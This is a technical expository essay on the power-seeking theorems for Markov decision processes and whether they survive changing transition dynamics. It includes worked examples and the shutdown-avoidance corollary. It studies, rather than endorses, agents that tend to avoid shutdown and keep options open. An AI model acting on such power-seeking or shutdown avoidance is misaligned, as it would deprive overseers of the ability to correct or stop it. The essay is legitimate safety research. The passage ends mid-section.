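# Power-seeking theorems when transition functions change over time

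## What the power-seeking theorems prove and where they assume fixed dynamics

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about the choices of an ideal decision-maker whose goal is unspecified. They grew out of the instrumental convergence thesis, an informal argument made by Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. It holds that intelligent agents with very different final goals would converge on the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and gathering resources, because these help with almost any goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proved a formal version of the thesis. It showed that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown.

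The proof assumes a model whose rules never change, so a door that opens onto a corridor today will always open onto that corridor. Real environments do change, as when people brick up doors or cut new ones, and it is not obvious how much of the result still holds when they do. That depends on exactly what the theorems claim and which steps of the proof require fixed rules.

### States, policies and visit distributions

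The model is a Markov decision process (MDP) with a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and a transition function T. At each time step the agent is in one state s and takes one action a, and T(s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached s. In Pac-Man, a state is the whole picture on the screen, an action is a push of the joystick, and T is the game's program.

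A reward function R assigns a number to each state. A policy π is a rule that picks an action in each state. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, so at γ = 1/2 a reward two steps away counts a quarter as much as the same reward now. An optimal policy earns at least as much total discounted reward as any other policy, from every starting state.

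Turner and colleagues separate what the agent is able to do from what the reward function favours. Leave the rewards out for a moment, follow policy π from state s, and record how much discounted time the agent spends in each state. The record is a vector, the visit distribution:

f(π, s) = Σ γ^t · E[e(s_t)], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here s_t is the state at time t, and e(x) is the vector with a 1 in the entry for state x and 0 everywhere else. The entries of f add up to 1/(1 − γ). If r is the vector of rewards, the value of the policy is the dot product f · r. Each policy corresponds to one such vector, and the set F(s) of all these vectors represents the options available to the agent at s. An optimal agent follows a policy whose vector has the largest dot product with r.

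A small environment from the paper illustrates the menus (state names are simplified). From a starting state, the agent can move to a left room, a right room, or an "off" state, and it can never leave whichever one it enters. The right room has two states, R1 and R2, and the agent can stay in either or move between them. The left room has L1 and L2, but the agent cannot stay in L2 and has to go back to L1.

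At "off", the menu of visit distributions has one item, e(off)/(1 − γ). At L1 it has two, because the agent can stay there forever or alternate between L1 and L2. Alternating gives (e(L1) + γ·e(L2))/(1 − γ²). At R1 the agent can also stay or alternate, but it has a third option of moving to R2 and staying there, which gives e(R1) + (γ/(1 − γ))·e(R2).

### POWER, orbits and "most"

Power, on the account that Turner and colleagues adopt from philosophy, is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their measure of it, written POWER, averages the best attainable value over a distribution D of reward functions:

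POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

V_R(s, γ) is the optimal value from s under R, and the expectation is over reward functions R drawn from D. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot change its current state. After the first step, the visit weights add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the factor in front, (1 − γ)/γ, turns the remaining total into a weighted average of single-step rewards, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

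Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The "off" state then has POWER 1/2, the mean of one draw. R1 has POWER 2/3, the expected maximum of two draws. L1 has POWER (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 at γ = 0.9, because an agent starting there can visit L2 only every other step. One action seeks more POWER than another when the expected POWER of the state it leads to is at least as high.

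All this depends on D. Put the whole reward on "off", and "off" has the highest POWER of any state. To say that goals *in general* favour the right room, one needs a way of counting goals that does not start from a favoured distribution, and the paper's answer is the orbit. Take any reward function and reassign its numbers among the states in every possible way. The resulting set of variants is its orbit. (The same operation works on distributions, and a single reward function is the special case of a distribution with all its weight on one point.) For two quantities f1 and f2 that depend on the reward, write f1 ≥most f2 when, in every orbit,

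number of variants with f1 > f2 ≥ number of variants with f1 < f2.

This condition is weaker than "most" in ordinary English, because it ignores ties and allows an even split. But it must hold in every orbit. If D draws each state's reward independently from the same distribution, permuting the states leaves D unchanged, so the orbit has one member and f1 ≥ f2 holds for D itself.

The remaining definition uses symmetry to compare sets of vectors. A set X contains a copy of X' when some relabelling φ of the states, which swaps pairs of states and leaves the rest unchanged, maps X' into X. For example, swapping L1 with R1 and L2 with R2 maps the two-item menu at L1 into the three-item menu at R1, leaving "move to R2 and settle" unmatched.

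### Three outcomes, six permutations

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the counting with a simple example. Pac-Man stands next to a ghost. If he goes left, he dies at once, but if he goes right, he can still choose between two other endings, one with a cherry and one with an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the three endings in six ways.

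| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best ending | Optimal move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | ghost | left (dies) |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | ghost | left (dies) |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry | right (survives) |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry | right (survives) |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple | right (survives) |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple | right (survives) |

Survival is best in four of the six rows because each row where death is best corresponds to two where survival is best. Swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's gives one of them, and swapping it with the apple's gives the other. No two rows where death is best correspond to the same survival row.

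The argument still holds when outcomes tie. With utilities 10, 10 and 0, there are only three distinct variants. The ghost ties with a fruit in two of them, and survival is strictly better in the third, so no variant strictly favors the ghost. Turner and Tadepalli also show that the argument doesn't require an optimal agent, only a retargetable one, meaning that permuting the agent's goal parameter can move its choice from one set of outcomes to the other.

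### The results of 2021

The four statements in the paper that matter most for what follows use one more piece of notation, F_nd(s). This is the menu at s without the items that are never the unique best choice, whatever the reward function and discount rate. Alternating between R1 and R2 is one such item, because settling in the better of the two always does at least as well.

Proposition 6.6 compares states. If F(s) contains a copy of F_nd(s'), then for every γ from 0 to 1

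POWER_D(s, γ) ≥most POWER_D(s', γ),

for all distributions D with bounded rewards. If F_nd(s) also has an item outside the copy of F_nd(s'), the reverse "most" inequality fails for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. The proof is the Pac-Man argument in general form. Suppose some D gives s' the higher POWER, and let φD be the same distribution with its states relabelled by φ. Then

POWER_φD(s') ≤ POWER_D(s) < POWER_D(s') ≤ POWER_φD(s).

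The last step holds because the options at s include a relabelled copy of every useful option at s'. The first step applies the same fact to φD, and it relies on φ being a swap because applying a swap twice restores D. So every distribution that favors s' has its own partner that favors s.

Proposition 6.9 compares actions. Let F(s | a) be the items on the menu at s that begin with action a, and suppose F(s | a) contains a copy of F(s | a'). If a' can never lead back to s, then a tends to seek more POWER than a', in the sense of the "most" inequality. If, in addition to the copy, the agent can get from s to the states behind a and a' only by taking one of those two actions there (or an action with identical effects), then a also tends to be optimal:

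P_D(s, a, γ) ≥most P_D(s, a', γ),

where P_D(s, a, γ) is the probability that some optimal policy takes a at s when the reward function comes from D. Both conclusions hold for all γ from 0 to 1. In the small environment, going right beats going left on both counts.

The paper separates its conclusions about POWER and optimality probability because an action that leads to a state with more POWER can be less likely to be optimal. One of its appendices describes an environment where the state with more POWER is a detour for most goals. With uniform random rewards and in the limit γ = 1, the action leading to that state, which has POWER 3/4, is optimal with probability 1/3, while an action leading to a state with POWER 2/3 is optimal with probability 2/3.

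Turner and colleagues concede that the symmetries in these two propositions are hard to satisfy, since the copy has to match step by step. Their main theorem asks for less by looking only at where the agent ends up. For this they let γ go to 1 and define the recurrent state distributions

RSD(s) = { lim (1 − γ)·f(π, s) as γ → 1, over all policies π },

which give the long-run share of time in each state. Settling in R2 gives e(R2). Alternating in the left room gives half L1 and half L2. A policy is average-optimal when its long-run distribution has the highest average reward from every state.

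Theorem 6.13 then runs as follows. Let G and G' be two subsets of RSD(s). Suppose G contains a copy of G', and suppose no state that occurs in G or G' also occurs in any of the other members of RSD(s) that could be uniquely best. Then

P_D(G, average) ≥most P_D(G', average):

average-optimal policies tend to end up in the larger set. The reverse fails if G has a potentially uniquely best member outside the copy.

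Corollary 6.14 is the version that bears on shutdown. Call a state a 1-cycle if some action lets the agent remain there with certainty. If the agent can settle in state x or in at least one other 1-cycle, then

P_D(RSD(s) without e(x), average) ≥most P_D({e(x)}, average),

and with a third 1-cycle the reverse fails. Average-optimal agents tend not to end up in any particular 1-cycle. For an ordinary 1-cycle this is a mild claim: a robot that tends not to idle for ever in the middle of a room may still pass through the middle of the room. A terminal state is different, because every action there leads back to the same state. An agent that enters it ends up in it. So if shutdown is a terminal state and other places to settle exist, average-optimal policies tend to stay out of shutdown altogether.

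Researchers dispute how much can be inferred about any actual agent from such a count. Turner and colleagues themselves note that the orbit gives each variant equal weight, while designers are more likely to specify some variants than others. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent maximises its own values and not permutations of them, so facts about permutations do not directly predict its behaviour. Thorstad also offers a counterexample in spirit, which replaces the single "off" state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, each one step from every other, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of either room, and the same propositions now favour entering it. This could be read as a threat with an easy fix, but Thorstad leans towards reading it as a sign that counting states was never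 a good guide to motivation. It is hard to see why a sophisticated agent would care how many such states are available to it.

Dreamland makes a plainer point too. Nobody touched the reward functions. The verdict flipped because somebody redrew T.

### Where the proofs use fixed dynamics

Turner and colleagues state the fixed-dynamics condition explicitly when they discuss Pac-Man, writing that "Fixing the dynamics, as the reward function varies", going right tends to be average-optimal. The condition enters in several places, some more serious than others.

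It begins with the transition function, which takes a state and an action and no date. In the proofs, each policy therefore has one matrix, T^π, and the t-th power of that matrix gives the distribution over states after t steps. The visit distribution is a geometric series in a single matrix, with a closed form:

f(π, s) = Σ (γT^π)^t e(s) = (I − γT^π)⁻¹ e(s).

If the transition function varies over time, with matrix T_t^π at time t, the matrix power becomes the product T_{t−1}^π ⋯ T_1^π T_0^π. The entries of f still add up to 1/(1 − γ), since that requires only that probabilities sum to one at each step. But the closed form no longer holds, and neither does the lemma that each entry of f is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Turner and colleagues use that lemma to prove that POWER is continuous all the way to γ = 1.

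An example worked out here from the definitions shows that this loss can occur. The system has two states, A and B, and a single action. Its schedule puts it in B at the square times 0, 1, 4, 9, … and in A at all other times. The visit weight of B is then 1 + γ + γ⁴ + γ⁹ + …, which is not a ratio of polynomials in γ.

A varying T also means that the agent's options from R1 may differ between noon and midnight, so F(s) has to become F_t(s), and POWER needs a time index as well. A claim that state s has more POWER than state s' then has to specify the time.

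The paper considers only stationary policies, which take the same action whenever the agent is in the same state. Under fixed rules, no other plan, such as waiting at R1 for five steps before moving to R2, can beat the best stationary policy, and every reward function has a stationary policy that is optimal from all states at once. The proof of Proposition 6.6 relies on the second fact when it swaps an average over starting states with a maximum over policies.

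When the transition function changes over time, there may be no optimal stationary policy. For example, suppose an agent keeps returning to a fork where the left door leads to the reward before time 10 and the right door leads to it afterwards. The best policy switches doors at time 10, which no stationary policy can do. Policies therefore have to depend on time, and over an infinite horizon there are infinitely many of them, but the paper's lemmas about best and dominated items cover only finite sets of vectors.

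The theorems also rely on the set of states being finite. An orbit is a set of permutations of a finite list, and "at least as many" compares two finite numbers. One can try to restore a fixed T by including the current time in the state, but this makes the set of states infinite if time has no end.

The long-run results depend on a limit that always exists when T is fixed and there are finitely many states. If T keeps changing, the limit may not exist, in which case there are no recurrent distributions to compare in Theorem 6.13.

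The shutdown argument also assumes that shutdown is permanent. A terminal state is one that every action leads back to, at every time step, so an agent that enters it never leaves. The last step of the argument relies on this when it infers that the agent never enters shutdown from the claim that it does not end up there. If an operator may switch the machine back on next year, the agent could enter shutdown and later leave it, so the inference fails.

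Proposition 6.9 also depends on fixed dynamics, though less obviously. Its conditions concern which states the agent can never reach, or can reach only through a given action, and a transition that becomes possible later can make either kind of condition false.

According to the paper, irregular randomness in the environment can make the similarity condition of Theorem 6.13 hard to satisfy, and the paper leaves "almost similar" sets to future work. This difficulty is related to that of changing dynamics, but it concerns an irregular T that stays constant over time.

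### Four kinds of drift

To let the rules change, replace T with a sequence T_0, T_1, T_2, …, where T_t(s, a) gives the next-state probabilities for an action at time t. Drift is any change along this sequence. The notation hides a distinction that turns out to matter a good deal, namely what the agent can find out about the sequence and when. The table of six permutations is small enough to show the difference. Suppose the corridor to the apple may close just after Pac-Man's first move, and that anyone who then heads for the apple slides into the cherry instead. (The calculations that follow are worked out here from the published set-up.)

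An agent that knows the full schedule in advance can plan around it. If Pac-Man knows that the corridor will close, the value of going right is exactly the cherry's reward. That reward is higher than the ghost's in three rows of the table and lower in the other three. The "most" inequality still holds, but only with equality, so its reverse also holds and the tendency to survive has disappeared.

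In an observed random change, chance picks the rule and the agent sees which rule is in force before it acts. Suppose the corridor closes with probability q, and Pac-Man sees at the fork whether it has closed. Going right is then worth (1 − q) times the better fruit plus q times the cherry. Five of the six rows have the same result as under fixed rules. In the sixth, with the ghost at 5, the cherry at 0 and the apple at 10, going right is worth 10(1 − q), which is more than the ghost's 5 only if q is below 1/2. Survival is therefore the better choice in four of the six rows when q is below 1/2, and in three when q is above 1/2.

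A hidden change gives the agent no such signal. The screen no longer determines what an action will do, so the problem is no longer fully observable, and Turner and colleagues restrict their results to fully observable problems. The outcome now depends on what the agent believes. If Pac-Man believes the rules are fixed, he goes right in four of the six rows, as before. In one of those four, he heads for an apple worth 10 but reaches a cherry worth 0, when he could have had the ghost, worth 5. He still tends to choose the direction that he believes keeps his options open, even though the change has removed those options.

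The last kind is a single change at time k, where the transition rule is T until k and T' from then on. It overlaps with the other kinds, since the date of the change may be public, random or concealed, and the closing corridor is an example. It deserves separate treatment because everything after k is an ordinary MDP, so the 2021 theorems apply there with T' in place of T. Problems arise only for choices made before k whose consequences extend past k, because the options available at those choices depend on both T and T'.

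As of December 2026, no published theorem appears to cover power-seeking under a general T_t. Thorstad observes that most later power-seeking theorems build on the 2021 model. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the settings in which researchers have proved or measured power-seeking: optimal policies under symmetric reward distributions, learned goals under assumptions about training, and reinforcement learning in small gridworlds. The list does not include changing dynamics. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) moves to an abstract decision-theoretic framework and proves a different kind of limit, that no notion of power useful for nearly all goals can rank every pair of options.

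The closest related work is *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, in which Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) ask whether an agent known to be safe in one setting is also safe in a similar one. They have in mind the move from testing to deployment, which is close to a single change in the transition function. Their starting point, unlike that of the power-seeking theorems, is an agent that does not seek power, and they ask whether it stays that way.

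## Results that carry over because they never mention dynamics

The 2021 proofs depend on fixed rules because they derive the agent's options from a transition function. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli extended the 2021 results beyond optimal agents. Their general theorems avoid this dependence because they start from the options and contain no transition function.

### Retargetable decision-makers

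Let f(X | θ) be the probability that a decision-maker picks an outcome from the set X when its goal parameter is θ. The parameter can be a reward function or any other list of numbers that influences the decision. Let A and B be sets of outcomes, such as dying to the ghost for A and the two fruits for B. Under Definition 3.5, f is *n-retargetable* from A to B if, for each θ, there are n permutations φ₁, …, φₙ that meet three conditions. The conditions concern the variants in the orbit of θ under which the decision-maker favours A, meaning f(A) exceeds f(B).

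1. Applying any φᵢ to such a variant gives one under which the decision-maker strictly favours B.
2. The permuted variant is still an allowed parameter.
3. Two different permutations never give the same result, even when applied to two different A-favouring variants.

An agent that always walks into the ghost fails the first condition because changing the parameter doesn't affect what it does. An agent that picks an ending at random satisfies the condition trivially because it never favours the ghost.

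Theorem 3.6 states that if f is n-retargetable from A to B, then in every orbit

number of variants with f(B) > f(A) ≥ n × number of variants with f(B) < f(A).

The inequality f(B | θ) ≥ⁿmost f(A | θ) is the earlier "most" inequality with a factor of n added. It implies that B does at least as well as A in at least n/(n + 1) of each orbit.

The proof counts variants within one orbit. If W is the set of variants in the orbit that favour A, then applying each of φ₁, …, φₙ separately to W gives n new sets. The first two conditions ensure that these sets contain only allowed variants that favour B. Each set has exactly as many members as W, because a permutation never sends two variants to the same one. The third condition ensures that no two of the new sets overlap. So the orbit contains at least n times as many B-favouring variants as A-favouring ones. In the Pac-Man table, W has two rows and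 n is 2, which gives the four rows for survival.

The factor n depends on the third condition. Turner and Tadepalli construct a decision function on the three Pac-Man endings for which both swaps always turn a ghost-favouring variant into a fruit-favouring one, but the two sets of results overlap. Three variants favour the ghost and three favour the fruit, so the inequality holds for n = 1 and fails for n = 2.

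This argument does not refer to states, time steps or transitions. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) reuses the definition and the theorem for trained agents.

### From parameters to sets of outcomes

Checking the three conditions for every parameter would be laborious, so an appendix to the 2022 paper replaces them with a condition on the options. Suppose there are d possible outcomes, which might be states of an MDP, whole trajectories or physical items. An outcome lottery is a vector of non-negative weights, one for each outcome, that describes what a choice brings about. Let C be the set of all lotteries the agent can choose from, let A and B be subsets of C, and let u be a vector of utilities. The expected utility of a lottery x is the dot product x · u.

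B contains n copies of A when there are n relabellings φ₁, …, φₙ of the outcomes, each made up of swaps, such that φᵢ maps A to a subset Bᵢ of B and leaves every other Bⱼ unchanged. For example, the two fruits contain two copies of the ghost.

Theorem A.13 covers any decision rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available lotteries. Let p(X | u) be the probability that the rule selects a member of X from C. If B contains n copies of A, and each φᵢ also maps the whole set C to itself, then

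p(B | u) ≥ⁿmost p(A | u).

To see why, suppose that u favours A. Then

p(B | φᵢu) ≥ p(Bᵢ | φᵢu) = p(A | u) > p(B | u) ≥ p(Bᵢ | u) = p(A | φᵢu),

so the permuted utilities φᵢu favour B. The two "≥" steps hold because a rule is at least as likely to choose from a set as from a part of it. The two equalities hold because relabelling the lotteries and the utilities together leaves every dot product unchanged. They also use the condition on C. If φᵢ changed C, the relabelled agent would be choosing from a different menu, and its probabilities could differ.

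Proposition A.11 applies this to particular rules when C is finite. The table shows the probability that Pac-Man dies when the three endings have utilities 10, 5 and 0. Each column represents two of the six variants. The first four rows follow figures in the 2022 paper, and the last two are calculated here from its definitions.

| Decision rule | Ghost worth 10 | Ghost worth 5 | Ghost worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
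| Optimal: take the best lottery | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Anti-optimal: take the worst | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Boltzmann: weight each lottery by the exponential of its utility | 0.993 | 0.007 | below 0.001 |
| Satisficing: pick at random among those worth at least 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Best-of-k: draw k = 2 at random, keep the better | 5/9 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Quantilizing: draw at random from the top half | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

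The proposition also covers an agent that picks at random among tied best options. Under five of the six rules in the table, two variants favour death and four favour survival. Under the sixth, the satisficer, two variants favour survival and four are indifferent, which still satisfies the inequality because no variant favours death. Perhaps most surprisingly, the anti-optimal agent, which tries to do as badly as possible, also tends to survive, since most of the worst endings also require survival.

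### The option set when the rules change

These theorems take a set of vectors as input and place no condition on how the set was produced, so it can also come from an environment whose rules change.

Let T₀, T₁, T₂, … be any schedule of transition functions that the agent knows. A policy is now a sequence π = (π₀, π₁, …), where πₜ picks an action for each state at time t. Starting from state s at time 0 and running to a horizon H, the policy produces the vector

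x(π) = Σ γ^t · Tᵗ⁻¹ ⋯ T¹ T⁰ e(s), summed over t = 0, 1, …, H.

Each superscript on T is a time index. Tᵗ is the matrix that Tₜ and πₜ produce together, and the term for t = 0 is e(s). For a choice made at a later time k, the product starts with Tᵏ. If the goal concerns only the state at a deadline H, x(π) is the last term without its discount. In either case, x(π) is a list of d numbers, one for each state, and it doesn't show whether one matrix or many produced it. Let C be the set of all such vectors.

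The transferred theorem follows by substitution:

*Let A and B be subsets of C. If B contains n copies of A by relabellings φ₁, …, φₙ, and each φᵢ maps C to itself, then p(B | u) ≥ⁿmost p(A | u) for every decision rule that selects from C with probabilities that depend only on expected utility.*

Reward still depends only on the state, so u is the same at every step, and a relabelling that swaps two rooms must swap them at every step. The agent chooses among vectors rather than policies, so two policies with the same vector count as one option. This doesn't affect an optimal agent, but a satisficer that draws at random from a list of policies could behave quite differently from one that draws from a list of vectors.

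The condition on C is demanding, and extra options in B can break it. For optimal choice, a lemma elsewhere in the 2022 paper requires only that the relabellings preserve what remains of C after removing the members of B that belong to none of the n copies. The removed options cannot undermine the result, because if one of them is best, the best choice is still in B.

The weaker condition explains the earlier result about the closing corridor. If Pac-Man sees at the fork whether the corridor to the apple has closed, his choices produce three vectors: the ghost for certain, the cherry for certain, and a mixture of cherry with probability q and apple with probability 1 − q. The mixture is an extra way to survive, and swapping ghost and cherry leaves the set of the other two vectors unchanged. Survival must therefore be preferred in at least half of the variants with a strict preference, as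 it was for every q.

### Finite and infinite horizons

Over a finite horizon of H steps, an agent with m actions in each of d states has m^(dH) time-dependent policies, because it has m^d ways to act at each step. Two actions, five states and ten steps give 2⁵⁰ policies, about 10¹⁵. However large this number is, C is finite, so Proposition A.11 applies to every rule in the table, for distributions over reward functions as well as for single reward functions.

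Without a deadline, the agent can make infinitely many choices, and C is usually infinite. The orbits do not grow with it. An orbit permutes the rewards of d states, so it has at most d! members whether the agent acts for ten steps or for ever, and "n times as many" still compares two finite numbers. Theorem 3.6 does not assume a finite environment, and Theorem A.13 does not require C to be finite. The remaining question is whether each decision rule still makes sense on an infinite menu. (The checks that follow are worked out here.)

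Results about optimal choice carry over provided that a best option exists, which is always true when γ is below 1. Two policies that agree on their first N actions in every state have visit distributions that differ by at most 2γ^(N+1)/(1 − γ) in total, so the distant future hardly affects a policy's vector. Some sequence of policies has values that approach the supremum. Because there are only finitely many ways to act at each date, some policy agrees with members of that sequence on longer and longer opening stretches, and this policy attains the supremum. The argument holds however T changes. It also covers anti-optimal choice and the weaker condition on C for optimal agents.

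The other rules can fail when the menu C is infinite. A Boltzmann agent divides by a sum over all the lotteries in C. If rewards are bounded, every term is larger than some fixed positive number, so the sum is infinite. The satisficer's fraction can become infinity over infinity. Best-of-k and quantilizing, as Proposition A.11 defines them, start from a uniform draw over C, and an infinite list has no uniform distribution. With another starting distribution, the rule would no longer depend on expected utilities alone. Turner and Tadepalli prove the quantilizing result only for the uniform case and conjecture a broader version. The transferred theorem is therefore safest for these rules when there is a deadline.

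The argument for optimal choice applies to any set of options that has a best one, including infinite sets, which the 2021 lemmas do not cover.

### A yard whose gates open at time 3

A small example, worked out here, applies the theorem to transitions that change at a known time. At time 0 an agent must leave a hall through one of two doors. The left door leads to a cellar, which the agent can never leave. The right door leads to a yard, which it can't leave until time 3. From time 3 onwards, gates lead from the yard to a shed and a tower, and the agent can enter either one or stay in the yard. Once inside the shed or the tower, it can't leave. The agent knows all this at the start.

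Suppose first that only the agent's location at time 5 matters. The agent can then be in the cellar, the yard, the shed or the tower, so C consists of four vectors, each with a single 1. Let A contain the cellar's vector and B the other three. Swapping the cellar with each of the other three locations gives three copies of A in B. Each swap leaves the other two copies unchanged and maps C to itself, so both conditions hold with n = 3.

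So in every orbit, at least three times as many reward functions favour the right door as favour the left. For example, there are 24 ways to assign the rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0 to the four rooms, and an optimal agent goes left in 6 of them and right in 18. The inequality also holds for a Boltzmann agent, a satisficer and the other agents in the table.

The date of the change matters only through its effect on C. If the gates open at time 5, they are no use before the deadline, so C shrinks to the cellar and the yard, and the 24 cases split 12 to 12.

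Now suppose the agent collects discounted reward at every step, forever, and the gates again open at time 3. Swapping the cellar and the yard turns "wait in the yard, then move to the shed" into "wait in the cellar, then move to the shed", which is impossible, so the full condition on C fails. The weaker condition holds because, after removing the plans that leave the yard, only "cellar forever" and "yard forever" remain, and the swap exchanges them. The guarantee drops from three-to-one to one-to-one and covers only optimal agents.

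That weaker guarantee is not excess caution. Both doors collect the hall's reward once, so it makes no difference to the choice. From time 1 on, the left door pays the cellar's reward at every step, while the right door pays a weighted average of

(1 − γ³) × yard + γ³ × best of yard, shed and tower.

At γ = 0.9 most of the weight is on the second term, and the 24 cases split 18 to 6 in favour of the right door, as before. At γ = 1/2 the first three steps in the yard carry 7/8 of the weight, and the split is exactly 12 to 12. The gates still open, and the agent's model includes this, but the agent discounts the future so heavily that the extra rooms no longer give the right door a majority.

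### What the transferred theorem leaves out

Under fixed rules, the copy condition can often be checked visually. Turner and colleagues draw the environment as a graph of states and arrows and look for a swap of states that fits the part behind one door into the part behind the other. The transferred theorem has no such test. In the yard example, the graph in force before time 3 has one place to end up behind each door, while the later graph has one behind the left door and three behind the right. Which graph gives the correct count for time 5 depends on when the change happens, and neither graph shows this. Checking the condition requires following the whole sequence of graphs and computing C.

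A stricter test works without computing C. Suppose a relabelling leaves the starting state in place and is a symmetry of every graph in the sequence, meaning that for each action in a state, some action in the relabelled state leads to the relabelled outcome. Then every policy has a mirror-image policy, and the relabelling maps C to itself. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, with the deadline at time 5, swapping the cellar with the shed preserves C but is not a symmetry of either graph.

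Counting options is no substitute for finding copies either. Suppose the maze floor turns to ice after Pac-Man's first move, so that heading for either fruit gets him that fruit with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. Going right still leaves two options against one. But with utilities 10, 8 and 0, a ghost worth 8 now beats the best gamble on the right, which is worth 7. The optimal choice is death in four of the six variants. On a dry floor it was death in two. Neither of the gambles is a relabelled version of certain death, so the theorem does not apply. (How small a departure from exact symmetry would be harmless is a separate problem.)

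The theorem also compares two parts of one menu at a single date, so it does not directly show whether a state has gained or lost POWER from one date to another.

Some of the paper's other results do assume an MDP with fixed transition rules. One strengthens the 2021 shutdown corollary. In the small environment with two rooms and an "off" state, avoiding "off" is average-optimal for at least three quarters of every orbit, where the 2021 result guaranteed half. The proof uses the recurrent state distributions of stationary policies, so replacing T with T_t is not enough to extend it to changing transitions.

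The objection that Thorstad raises to counting permutations carries over too, since the transferred theorem counts the same ones.

Theorem 3.6 does not assume a finite environment, but Turner and Tadepalli say they do not currently see how to apply it to infinite-state partially observable Markov decision processes, in which there are infinitely many possible states and the agent sees only part of the current one. This is probably because the count requires a finite list of rewards to permute.

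Using fewer parameters sometimes avoids this. In one analysis of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the reward depends only on how many keys, swords, torches and amulets the agent holds at the end. The permutations therefore act on four item weights, however many screens the game can show. When the weights are positive, an agent that maximises this reward leaves the first room at least three times as often as it stays, counting across each orbit.

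The limit matters especially for hidden changes, because the schedule is then part of the state that the agent cannot see. With finitely many possible schedules and a deadline, the agent has finitely many plans, each with one vector averaged over the agent's beliefs, so the finite theorem still applies. If the rules can drift in infinitely many ways, the problem can fall into the class that the paper leaves open.

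## Rewriting a changing environment as a fixed one by adding time to the state

In the yard example, checking the copy condition meant following a sequence of graphs. Researchers in reinforcement learning often avoid this by adding the time to the state. The rules for these time-stamped states never change, so the 2021 theorems apply to them directly if there are finitely many of them. But the theorems then count a different collection of goals, which can change the answer.

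### Giving every state a date

The fixed environment has a state (s, t) for each original state s and time step t = 0, 1, 2, …. Taking action a in (s, t) leads to (s', t + 1) with probability T_t(s' | s, a). The new transition rule, T*, has no time index because the time is already part of its input. In the yard example, the opening of the gates is represented by an arrow to the shed from (yard, 3) but not from (yard, 2).

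Adding time to the state is a standard technique. *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search* (2024) describes the usual model of changing rules, which Lecarpentier and Rachelson introduced in 2019, as a stationary MDP with time added to the state. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Allen, 2025) defines a policy in a changing environment as a list of sub-policies, one per time step. When each state includes the time, the whole list becomes a single stationary policy. This handles the fork where the better door changes at time 10, because the fork at time 9 and the fork at time 10 are now different states.

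Chen and Allen proved that an optimal policy always exists in this setting. They also tested learning algorithms in a small gridworld whose rules change over time. Ordinary Q-learning, which keeps one estimate for each state and action, failed to find the best route, but the versions adapted to changing rules found it.

With d states and a deadline H, the conversion produces d(H + 1) state-time pairs, plus one "end" state entered after the deadline. For example, five rooms and a deadline of ten steps give 56 states. Without a deadline, the number of pairs is infinite, but some schedules need only a finite clock. If the rules repeat every N steps, so can the clock. *Online Reinforcement Learning for Periodic MDP* (2022) pairs each state with its position in the cycle, which gives d × N states. If the rules change only once, at time k, the clock can stop at k.

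A finite clock that runs on its own must eventually repeat, so it can only represent schedules that eventually repeat. The earlier schedule that put a system in state B at the square times never repeats, so no finite clock can represent it.

Proposition 6.9 of Turner and colleagues requires that the action seeking less POWER never lead back to the state where the agent chose. Adding time to the state guarantees this, because (s, t) can't occur twice. The relabelling in the copy condition, however, can only match states that have the same time. A visit at time t has weight γ^t, so matching (cellar, 3) with (yard, 5) would require γ³ to equal γ⁵. The new graph also has no cycles before the deadline, which is a problem for the long-run theorems.

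### Regimes the agent can observe

Sometimes the rules depend on a condition that switches at random, such as whether a corridor is open, rather than on the date. If the agent can see this condition, or regime, the state becomes the pair (s, m), where m is the regime. When the regime switches independently of the agent's moves, the combined rule is

T*((s', m') | (s, m), a) = T_m(s' | s, a) · P(m' | m),

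where P(m' | m) is the probability that regime m' follows regime m. With M regimes this gives d × M states, even without a deadline. If the agent can influence the regime, P also depends on the action. If the switching probabilities themselves change with time, the state needs a clock as well.

Turner mentioned a similar conversion in a 2020 blog post, *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*. The post lists the assumptions behind an early version of the theorems and marks those Turner had since relaxed. One assumption is that the environment is Markov, meaning that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Turner converts "n-step Markovian" environments, in which the last n steps matter, into equivalent Markov ones.

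*Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021) gives an example of such a conversion. Each action takes effect m steps after the agent chooses it, so the new state consists of the current state and the m pending actions. With five rooms, two actions and a ten-step delay, there are 5 × 2¹⁰ = 5,120 new states.

Turner's remark therefore covers changes an agent can infer from the recent past, such as a door that locks for three steps after someone uses it. It does not cover changes that follow a calendar, because an agent that has waited in the yard for more than n steps has the same recent past on the day the gates open as on the day before. The post also still lists "finite and fully observable" among its assumptions, so the remark does not extend to an endless clock or a hidden regime.

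### Why a hidden regime is different

If the agent can't see the regime m, the pair (s, m) still follows a fixed rule, but the agent can't base its actions on m. Many policies defined on (s, m) are therefore unavailable to it.

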